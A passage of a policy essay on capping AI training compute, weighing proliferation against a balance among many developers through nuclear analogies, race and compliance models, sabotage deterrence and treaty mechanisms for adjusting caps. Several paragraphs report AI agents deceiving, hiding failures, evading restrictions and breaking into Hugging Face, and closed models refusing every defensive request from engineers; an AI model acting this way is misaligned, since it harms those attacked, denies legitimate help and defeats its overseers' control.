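Political scientists have had a similar argument about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz expected gradual spread to make governments more cautious. Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Perils of Proliferation* (1994), because military organisations handle the weapons, and their rigid routines and separate interests can lead them to act in ways that would be irrational for the country as a whole.

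Sagan argued that deterrence works only under certain conditions. An established nuclear power must not attack a newcomer while its arsenal is still small. Each side must build weapons that can survive a first strike, and nobody may fire them by accident or without permission. His cases show organisations coming close to violating these conditions:

- In the early 1950s, senior American officers favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but civilian leaders rejected it. Sagan feared that new nuclear states with weaker civilian control of the armed forces would lack this check.
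- During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American radar operators reported a missile launch from Cuba after confusing a training tape with a real attack.
- After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design was dangerously unstable. One said he would not want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk.
- In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil and started a war. Sagan later used this against the claim that nuclear weapons had made both sides cautious.

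A small AI developer that reaches the cap may resemble a new nuclear state. Even if nobody there wants a disaster, it may have too little experience and money to guard valuable models well, and its sales staff may want a release that its security staff would delay.

But two of Sagan's four cases come from the United States, the country with the longest experience of nuclear weapons. Experience also didn't prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to evade restrictions by agents based on Chinese models, but no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their operators' control. That may be because the models were less capable, not because their developers were more careful. Still, the lack of such evidence is a reason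 not to assume that a follower adds more risk than a leader does.

### Whether developers at a cap would still race

Competition could also make each holder less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can win by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

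A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε / μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε if it wins, and it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway. Gain and cost balance when:

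s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is above 1, teams choose complete safety. When more teams join, each takes less care, because it is less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but gains just as much from cutting precautions.

Each cell in the next table gives the chance of disaster with two teams and then with five, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

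| What teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| Only their own | 67%, 83% | 56%, 72% | 33%, 17% |
| Everyone's | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 0%, 0% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not always when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, where capability matters much more than cutting precautions, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

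A cap that works reduces e, because a developer loses much less by reaching the limit second if nobody may build a system powerful enough to dominate the others. As e approaches zero, the danger disappears in two of the three versions of the model, however many teams there are. In the third, where teams know only their own capability, some risk remains because a team that takes more care lets a less careful one win, but adding teams reduces that risk. So the model offers little support for limiting the number of developers while a cap holds. Competition for customers would still keep e above zero, though.

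The result becomes relevant again if the cap collapses or rises sharply. Convergence among developers corresponds to a lower μ, and as μ approaches zero, the teams in the model abandon all precautions. If twenty developers had similar models and similar numbers of chips, ending the cap would restore the prize and start an unusually close race.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Below a cap there is no single winner, and any of the twenty developers could have an accident. The chance of at least one accident therefore still rises with the number of developers, even when the race is over.

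### Why one developer's mistake is enough

Developers can misjudge whether to publish weights even if nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) models N agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each agent independently has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

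Suppose an action's true value is −1 and the errors in each agent's estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real case. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

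This argument still holds without the prize, because it never depended on self-interest. It also applies especially well to a cap. While the leader is far ahead, only it can release the world's most capable model, but once twenty developers have equally capable models, any of them can release one.

The numbers assume that developers make errors independently, but developers who read the same safety tests will often make the same mistake. Their release policies also differ far more than the calculation allows, and one developer that always publishes its weights creates as much risk of proliferation as a hundred that might. Chinese developers such as Z.ai regularly publish their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models closed.

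Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies such as sharing information, demanding stronger evidence when many others could act, and leaving the decision to a common institution. A treaty could do the last by requiring a regulator's approval before anyone publishes a model near the cap. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the general principle of conformity. It draws on a concession in the published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), that historical experience doesn't clearly support the principle. A rule of waiting for everyone's consent would have prevented good decisions as well as bad ones.

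The case for caution is stronger for publishing model weights than for most decisions because publication is permanent. AISI points out that once weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can remove its safeguards. Barnett adds that authorities might still contain weights shared with a limited group, though they could not easily verify that nobody had made further copies.

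### Agreement among many developers

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when one member can spoil a project that needs everyone. Suppose a pause would benefit everyone, with a true value of +1, but all the developers at a cap must agree to it, and they make the same errors as before. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 40% with three developers and 97% with twenty.

Governments can avoid some of this difficulty because they don't need every company's consent. If twenty developers operate in two countries, their governments can negotiate a limit and impose it by law. Barnett is therefore more concerned about AI development spreading to more countries, because each new government would want something in return for joining.

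The same distinction applies to monitoring. Several developers may rent chips in one data centre, where inspectors can watch them together, while a single company may spread its chips across dozens of sites. More developers still mean more code to examine, more employees who could leak it and more disputes about what counts as training. But reducing the number of developers without reducing the number of sites would save inspectors less work than proponents of the argument suggest.

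### The dangers of having few holders

When only a few companies have capable models, everyone else depends on those companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's engineers asked some of the leading closed models to help them understand the attack. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* reports that the models' safeguards blocked every request, and the engineers had to use open models instead. Companies also restrict their strongest cyber models to selected customers, so a hospital or a small government may have to defend itself with weaker tools.

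People disagree about whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection is strongest when defenders need months to repair old systems. Access to closed models before anyone publishes an equivalent would help these defenders, if the companies grant it.

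Having few holders also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. Three developers that each have a 10% yearly chance of an incident have a 27% chance of at least one between them, compared with 18% for ten developers at 2% each. And if one of the three used its models against everyone else, by choice or on its government's orders, only two other developers would have models of similar strength to resist with.

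## The case that many developers near the cap form a stable balance

Some people welcome convergence below a cap, because they fear a single dominant developer more than they fear many capable ones. They make four claims:

- No developer's models are so much better than the others' that it could dominate them.
- Rivals watch each other closely and know enough to recognise a violation.
- Haste gains a developer nothing, because everyone has to stop at the same limit.
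- Companies and countries with access to capable AI would lose by the collapse of the rule, so they have reason to defend it.

These claims are mostly about domination and racing, while the proliferation argument is mostly about misuse and accidents, so both could be right about the same group of developers.

### More nuclear states and fewer great powers

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). A government that starts a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, or to lose only part of what it has. If the enemy has even a few nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, no likely gain is worth the risk. A small arsenal can therefore deter a much stronger country. Sagan disputed Waltz's optimism, but even Waltz preferred slow spread to rapid spread, whereas developers under a fixed cap could converge quickly, within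 about three years.

In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and later work, Waltz argued that two was the safest number of great powers. Each of two powers knows who threatens it, watches everything the other does and relies on its own strength instead of on allies. With several powers, a government can misjudge who will oppose it, or leave a threat for someone else to deal with.

The two positions are compatible, because many countries can have nuclear weapons while only two have the economy and armed forces of a great power. Similarly, many developers could have a model at the training cap while only a few had enough chips to exceed it quickly.

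Karl Deutsch and David Singer reached the opposite conclusion about great powers in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They gave three main reasons:

- Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two powers, three for three and 45 for ten. With more pairs, two countries that clash over one issue are more likely to need each other, or a common partner, on another.
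- A government has limited attention. If it divides its attention equally, each rival gets all of it when there are two powers, half when there are three and a ninth when there are ten. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a dispute needs some minimum share of attention to grow into a war.
- When there are only two powers, each treats all of the other's new weapons as a threat. When there are more, a country directs only part of its build-up at any one rival, so each rival responds less.

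They conceded that a system of many powers would also break down eventually, but expected it to last longer. They hoped that governments would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in the meantime. Their argument therefore supports more great powers, but not more nuclear-armed countries.

Both theories are hard to apply to AI. A system above the danger level would threaten every rival at once, so adding rivals doesn't divide the threat as it does with tanks or missiles. Waltz's argument also depends on retaliation, but a developer with a permitted model can't threaten to destroy a city, and a cap that let it do so would be far too high. A balance between developers therefore has to come mainly from their ability to notice a violation and stop it.

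### Why Plan A spreads capability

Plan A is meant to let followers catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the ways the plan would delay superintelligence. Explaining the plan's priorities to Lawfare in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked loss of control over AI as the worst danger, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with weapons such as engineered viruses. Anyone who ranked terrorists near the top would find it much harder to support spreading the technology.

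Kokotajlo calls fully automated AI research a power grab, even if the resulting AIs obey their company perfectly. The company's chief executive might be able to use the AIs to control the US government. China and Russia would have reason to fear that the company would use the AIs to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo contrasts this power with nuclear weapons, which a president could hardly use to become a dictator at home. He thinks Americans therefore have a reason to want a deal with China even though their own companies are ahead.

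In the scenario, several companies in several countries reach the level at which the deal pauses progress. Their AIs become ordinary competing products, and no company is powerful enough to manipulate elections with them. Kokotajlo expects this to happen without any special allocation of chips, because others will catch up if companies have to publish their research and may not automate it at full speed. Other countries would also have something to lose if the deal failed. Astral Codex Ten describes offering them data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, though they would not really get a vote.

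The idea has some support inside the leading companies. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who doesn't agree with everything in the plan but loves its push for transparency and diffusion.

Critics doubt that a balance between governments would protect anyone else. One commenter on a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario argues that every plan to spread power has a near-identical version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that those governments would rationally choose that version. The United States and China could watch each other perfectly and still agree to read everyone's conversations with AI. Kokotajlo replies that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than a single dictator. His reply is stronger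 if the group is large, because ten governments would find it harder than two to agree to exploit everyone else. But the critique's author doubts that other democracies would have much influence, since China would object to any system in which they could outvote it.

Mowshowitz also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. That would be a serious problem for a balance in which everyone publishes their methods. Plan A relies partly on AIs from different companies and countries to monitor each other, and models that share a training method may share a flaw that this monitoring doesn't reveal.

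### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher balance in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a country would try to stop a rival that was approaching superintelligence, because the rival might gain overwhelming power or lose control of the system. The threatened country could spy on the project, then disrupt the training with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, attack the power supply or the data centre. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

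Countries could make this threat without a treaty. Mowshowitz sees Plan A's arrangement, in which the United States and China can destroy each other's data centres, as a version of the same idea.

The critique of Plan A points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. Judging whether a rival was close to superintelligence would depend on agreement among experts who rarely agree. A country might also use the threat to destroy data centres for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. A compute cap would at least give both sides a clearer line, because a limit in FLOP is easier to define than "close to superintelligence", but they would still have to be able to detect a training run that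 exceeded it.

More parties make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose each party has a 1% chance a year of mistakenly attacking any given rival. With n parties there are n(n − 1) possible attacks, since either member of a pair can strike first. The last column instead divides the 1% by the number of rivals to account for limited attention.

| Parties | Possible attacks | Yearly chance of at least one | If the risk falls with attention |
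|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 5.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 90 | 60% | 9.5% |

So divided attention makes the increase much smaller but does not reverse it. For ten parties to be safer than two, disputes that receive little attention would have to die out almost completely, as Deutsch and Singer supposed.

Covert sabotage also becomes harder to attribute as the number of parties grows. If there are only two, the victim knows whom to blame, but if there are ten, it has nine suspects and may retaliate against the wrong one. Each party might also prefer to let another take the risk of stopping a violation.

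However, the parties to this balance are the governments able to carry out an attack, and there can be far fewer of them than developers. Ten companies in the United States and China would still form a two-sided balance. A third side could emerge if mid-sized economies pooled their chips. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that together they probably have, or could soon get, enough computing power for frontier models.

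Hendrycks and his co-authors combine deterrence with efforts to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states. Their strategy supports a balance between a few governments much more than one between twenty developers.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when complying with a cap pays. Two developers each decide whether to comply or secretly race past the limit, with these payoffs in arbitrary units:

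- If both comply, each gets 6.
- If one races successfully while the other does not, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 0.
- If both race successfully, each gets 3, because both run a high risk of disaster.
- A racer that gets caught loses its run and pays a penalty, which leaves it with 0. A complying rival still gets 6.

Let p be the chance that a racer gets caught in time. If the rival complies, racing is worth 10(1 − p) on average and complying is worth 6. If the rival races, complying is worth 6p; racing is worth (1 − p)(3 + 7p), because a developer that escapes detection gets 10 if the rival is caught and 3 if it isn't.

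| Chance of detection | Rival complies: value of complying, racing | Rival races: value of complying, racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no cap) | 6, 10 | 0, 3 | Race |
| 20% (weak detection) | 6, 8 | 1.2, 3.5 | Race |
| 45% | 6, 5.5 | 2.7, 3.4 | Do as the rival does |
| 90% (strong detection) | 6, 1 | 5.4, 0.9 | Comply |

Without a cap, both developers race and each gets a payoff of 3, although each would get 6 if both held back. An enforced cap removes the temptation to race unless detection is weak. At detection rates between about 40% and 53%, each developer complies only if it expects the other to. At 45%, a developer should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to comply.

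#### A third player and a tenth

With more developers, each has less to gain from complying, because they share the same customers. Suppose the benefits of complying always total 12, and a lone racer can still win 10. Suppose also that each rival independently has a 30% chance of noticing a violation in time. The table shows whether a developer does better by racing when everyone else complies.

| Developers | Each one's benefit from complying | Detection needed | Actual chance of detection | Better choice |
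|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 40% | 30% | Race |
| 3 | 4 | 60% | 51% | Race |
| 10 | 1.2 | 88% | 96% | Comply |

Adding a third developer doesn't improve detection enough to make complying the better choice, but ten developers watch each other well enough that it is again. This is good support for the claim that rivals check one another, provided they watch independently. If all ten rely on the same inspectors, the tenth developer adds to the temptation to exceed the cap without improving detection. Rivals may also leave the watching to each other. If each of the nine rivals made only a ninth of the effort, and its chance of noticing a violation fell in proportion, the total chance of detection would be about 26%, less than with a single attentive rival.

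More players also make it harder to trust that everyone will comply. If each rival is 90% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is 90% with one rival, 81% with two and 39% with nine. Under the two-developer payoffs with 45% detection, a developer needs that chance to be at least 58% for complying to be the better choice, assuming that one racer in a group does as much damage as a racing rival does in the original game. A developer should therefore comply with one or two such rivals but race with nine.

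The payoffs are invented, so the percentages matter less than the factors that change them. Adding developers helps if it adds independent observers faster than temptation and mistrust. A regulator could get the same benefit with fewer developers by hiring more inspectors.

### Where the balance can fail

#### When attackers have the advantage

A balance between developers does not protect people from customers who misuse a developer's AI. Kokotajlo expects defenders to beat criminals in most areas because defenders will have more money and better AI. Biological weapons may be an exception, since one terrorist with a well-designed pathogen could do damage that even much better-equipped defenders could not contain.

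Plan A would ban the publication of more advanced model weights. In the discussion of the critique, a commenter predicts that without this ban, terrorists would engineer pandemics. One of the scenario's authors agrees that this would probably happen eventually but suggests that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. These defences don't exist yet, so they are a weak reason to let dangerous models spread now.

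#### When the holders are firms or criminals

Companies are in some ways easier to deter than countries. A government can fine them, imprison their executives or cut the power to their data centres. But a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose. If complying is worth only 1 to it instead of 6, racing is the better choice in the game unless the chance of detection is above 90%. Criminals who have stolen or downloaded a model may be impossible to deter, because nobody knows who or where they are.

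Companies also depend on their governments, so ten companies may not be independent of one another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that the United States has no predictable balance between AI firms and the state. It notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In a crisis, a government might take control of every developer in its territory, which would turn a balance among ten companies into a contest between two or three countries.

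#### When equal models hide unequal power

Suppose ten developers are at a cap of 10^26 FLOP and the danger level is again 10^27. If each has 100,000 H100s, a developer that broke the cap would need 290 days to reach the danger level. The other nine could reach it in about 32 days by combining their chips, so they could overtake the violator even if they noticed late.

If one of the ten has a million H100s instead, it needs 29 days and would finish before the other nine even if they pooled all their chips on the first day. In either case, responding by building the dangerous system first does nothing to prevent loss of control.

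Having more chips also lowers the chance of getting caught, because the run finishes sooner. If auditors check every two weeks and each audit has a 30% chance of exposing a forbidden run, a developer with 100,000 chips faces about 20 audits before it finishes and will almost certainly be caught. A developer with a million chips faces two audits, for a 51% chance of detection. With the payoffs from the two-developer game, racing is then worth 4.9 and complying is worth 6. A fleet the size of OpenAI's in December 2025 needs only 17 days and may face a single audit, which makes racing worth 7. Auditors therefore need to check the largest developers much more often than the rest.

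The inequality is even larger under a broader definition of power. OpenAI's *International Security* argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than any particular weapon. Two countries with equal models could still become very unequal if one had far more chips, factories and robots to put the models to use.

### When each case is stronger

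| Condition | Favours the balance case | Favours the proliferation case |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the cap | Permitted models cannot do catastrophic harm | Permitted models already can |
| Breakout time | Others have time to notice and stop a violation | A developer could finish before anyone responds |
| Model weights | Closed and well guarded | Published or easy to steal |
| Kind of holder | Governments and companies with much to lose | Criminals, failing companies and anyone who can stay hidden |
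| Number of holders | Enough to prevent domination, but few enough to identify a violator | So many that nobody can watch them all |

The height of the cap matters most. If a permitted model could help someone kill millions of people, good relations between developers would not make it safe. If permitted models are nearly harmless, the main danger is that someone exceeds the cap, so breakout time matters more than the number of developers. Twenty developers with few chips each would then be safer than three that each had enough chips to break out in two weeks.

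A regulator might not know whether its cap is above or below the danger level. The answer may also differ by type of harm, since permitted models might help with cyberattacks long before they could help cause a catastrophe. A government that fears a monopoly could reasonably accept ten developers at the cap and still require each to guard its models against thieves and criminal customers.

Publishing weights can undo such a compromise, because a single release lets an unlimited number of unknown people hold a model that was limited to ten known developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* argues that open-weight models prevent the concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. Banning publication near the cap would keep the holders few enough to deter, but it would disadvantage everyone else. The critique of Plan A points out that a mid-sized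 company can run an open model on its own servers, out of sight of AI providers and governments. Without open models, the company has to trust one of the ten developers.

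## Who changes the number: formulas, expert bodies or regulators

Almost every kind of cap needs someone to change the number after the law or treaty takes effect. A falling cap has to fall as algorithms improve, a staged cap has to rise when developers meet its conditions, and a frontier-relative cap needs a new figure whenever the frontier moves. Legislators can write a formula in advance, governments can leave the decision to an international expert body, or a legislature can delegate it to a regulator.

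| | Preset formula | International expert body | Regulator with delegated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate for expected changes, slow for surprises | Days if an official can act alone, a year or more if governments must meet first | Days or weeks in an emergency, otherwise months or years |
| Predictability | High until legislators change the formula | Low if an official can act alone | Moderate, because companies usually see a draft |
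| Resistance to lobbying | Strong between revisions | Depends on who appoints and pays the experts | Weaker, because companies can lobby or sue over each change |
| Use of new evidence | Only what the formula measures | Good | Good if the regulator has enough staff |
| Legal authority | Comes from the law itself | Needs a treaty, and usually national laws to apply it | Needs a clear grant of power from the legislature |

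### The formula in Europe's emissions cap

The EU's Emissions Trading System limits the total greenhouse gases that power stations, factories and airlines may emit. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. Every year the EU reduces the number of allowances it issues by a fixed percentage of a past baseline, so the cut is the same size each year (about 43 million allowances from 2021). A company deciding whether to build a power station can work out the cap a decade ahead, provided the formula stays the same.

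Legislators have changed it several times:

- A 2009 law set the annual cut at 1.74% from 2013.
- The recession that began in 2008 reduced industrial output, and companies accumulated about two billion spare allowances. In 2014 the EU postponed the sale of 900 million allowances to support the price. The European Parliament had rejected the plan in April 2013 and accepted a revised version that July.
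- In 2015 the EU created a reserve that automatically holds back allowances when the surplus grows too large. It began operating in 2019.
- In 2018 legislators raised the annual cut to 2.2% from 2021.
- In 2023 they raised it again, to 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028, and removed another 117 million allowances in two steps.

The last two reforms took 32 and 22 months from proposal to adoption. In the meantime the cap kept falling at the old rate. The main advantage of a formula is that it continues to apply during a deadlock. But the original formula didn't adjust for a recession, and legislators needed years to correct it. The reserve is an improvement because it responds to a measured surplus without another vote.

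A compute formula would have to lower the cap much faster than an emissions formula, which cuts it by about 4% of the baseline a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute cap has to fall by 67% a year to hold capability steady. The formula would also have to divide the cap by a fixed factor each year instead of subtracting a fixed amount, because subtracting the first year's cut again would take the cap below zero in the second year.

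### What a compute formula would measure

How fast a compute cap should fall depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Legislators could guess that rate and write it into the law, or have someone measure it each year. Emissions inspectors don't need a similar measure of efficiency, because they can estimate a steel factory's emissions from the fuel it burns.

The measurement could use a fixed test. Suppose the best model trained with 10^26 FLOP reaches a certain score, and a year later another developer reaches the same score with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Efficiency has improved about 3.3-fold, so a cap that started at 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

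If that developer hides its method and the best visible model needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula lowers the cap only to that level. The developer can then train a model with 1.7 times the effective compute that the formula was supposed to allow, while its rivals still use worse methods. Developers with the best algorithms therefore have the most to gain from concealing them.

A follower far below the cap has the opposite incentive. A lower cap restrains the leader but does not yet affect the follower, so the follower benefits if efficiency appears to be improving quickly. It could create that impression by tuning a small model to the test or leaving some operations out of its reported total.

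A regulator could avoid both problems by training its own reference models with published methods. Small runs would be cheap, but they would miss methods that help only in larger runs. They would also miss secret methods unless inspectors could read developers' code. The test would need replacing once models scored close to full marks, and whoever chose the new test would influence the next cap.

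### The bodies in MIRI's draft agreement

In MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, a Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. The draft contains no formula for these changes. The body could require tests of models trained within the limits to check whether the thresholds are still low enough. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

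Its Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years and can dismiss, can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country can end it by withholding approval.

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. Under the rule, no single government can raise the cap, but no single government can permanently lower it either if algorithms improve despite the research ban. The rule therefore protects the intended level of capability only if the ban works.

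*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI and has different voting rules. Its 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten members that all the treaty's parties elect for two-year terms. The Director-General has the same 30-day power, but if the council can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a simple majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Exceptions that allow runs above the cap need a two-thirds majority.

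A majority vote makes it much harder for one government to block a needed cut. But it also means the United States or China could lose a vote on its own industry's future, which would make either country less likely to join. The two-member council is more realistic, but the companies it regulates could stop a change by persuading just one of the two governments. The two governments would also pay the technical body's regular budget.

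### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets governments tighten a limit without negotiating a new treaty. Panels of scientists, economists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on possible substitutes for those chemicals. Any government can then propose an adjustment, which the members must receive at least six months before they meet to decide on it.

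Members try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If that fails, they can adopt it with the votes of two-thirds of those present, provided these include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification, and no parliament has to ratify it.

Members have used this procedure to make deadlines years earlier. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, a family of refrigerants and propellants, by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had later deadlines.

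The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure covers only chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new group of chemicals, members need an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. A compute treaty could make the same distinction. Governments could lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP by adjustment, but would need an amendment to restrict how people run finished models.

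Governments setting a compute cap may lack the substitutes and direct measurements that helped the Montreal members. Chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell, so some manufacturers had reason to accept a faster phase-out. An AI company with a low cap can sell more access to its existing models, but it has no obvious substitute for a more capable one. The ozone panels could also measure the gases and the damage directly, but nobody knows how to measure the danger level for AI.

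### Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act

The EU has given a regulator power to change a compute threshold. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers duties and forbids nothing, but the procedure for changing it could also be used to change a cap. Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It does so by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by an EU law.

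The obligation is weaker than it sounds, because the Commission judges when a change is necessary. "State of the art" could also justify a change in either direction. Leading models now take far more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to identify only the most advanced models. But better algorithms have made models trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower it if it is meant to identify dangerous ones. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted in 2025 that a higher threshold would suit the EU's push for simpler rules, while a lower one would account for the efficiency of DeepSeek's models. A law that delegated power over a cap would have to specify whether the number should track the compute used to train leading models or a fixed level of capability.

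The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 FLOP, almost two years after the act entered into force. In 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would tell member states at a meeting on 18 September about its plan to update the threshold. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption that a model is risky. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities in February 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change, although EU governments and experts had urged one.

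During the same period, the EU's legislature amended the act itself. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the member governments adopted it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. It entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it gives companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Legislators had a deadline because those rules had been due to apply in August. There is no such deadline for updating the threshold, and the supposedly faster procedure for doing so has not produced any change.

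A fixed timetable might help. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, advised the Commission to adjust the threshold over time, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. A law could go further and require the Commission to publish, by a set date each year, either a new number or its reasons for keeping the old one.

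#### The scientific panel

The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent experts, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms, publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Commission a formal alert that a model poses a risk across the EU or is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The Commission can then designate that individual model as a systemic risk, even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. A third of the members can also ask the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, to request information from a developer, but the office may refuse.

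The EU AI Act's expert panel advises on which models carry systemic risk but can't change the compute threshold. Its members can respond to evidence without worrying about an election, and the Commission remains responsible for the decision. But the Commission announced the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the act entered into force. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff that July.

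The Commission is confident that this is enough. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the act's ability to keep up with AI and cited the panel's recommendations. At the time, her officials were reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures.

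### Changing a cap under American law

California's SB 53 leaves the decision with elected legislators. Every year from 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The legislature can then pass a new law or ignore the advice. Anthropic's proposed federal framework of June 2026 also provides for an annual review. Leaving the decision with legislators is easy to defend on democratic grounds, but it gives companies another chance to lobby against each change, and the threshold stays the same if legislators do nothing.

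Congress could instead let a federal agency change a cap, within limits set by the Supreme Court. Since 1928 the Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when delegating power to it. The test is lenient. The Court has struck down laws for failing it only in 1935, and in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a telecoms subsidy whose cost Congress had left to an agency. A law telling an agency to keep permitted models below a described level of danger would probably meet the test, but a law letting the agency choose any cap it liked might not.

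The Court is stricter about agencies that find large powers in vague laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. A cap on AI training would almost certainly count as one, so an agency couldn't base it on a general duty to protect consumers or national security.

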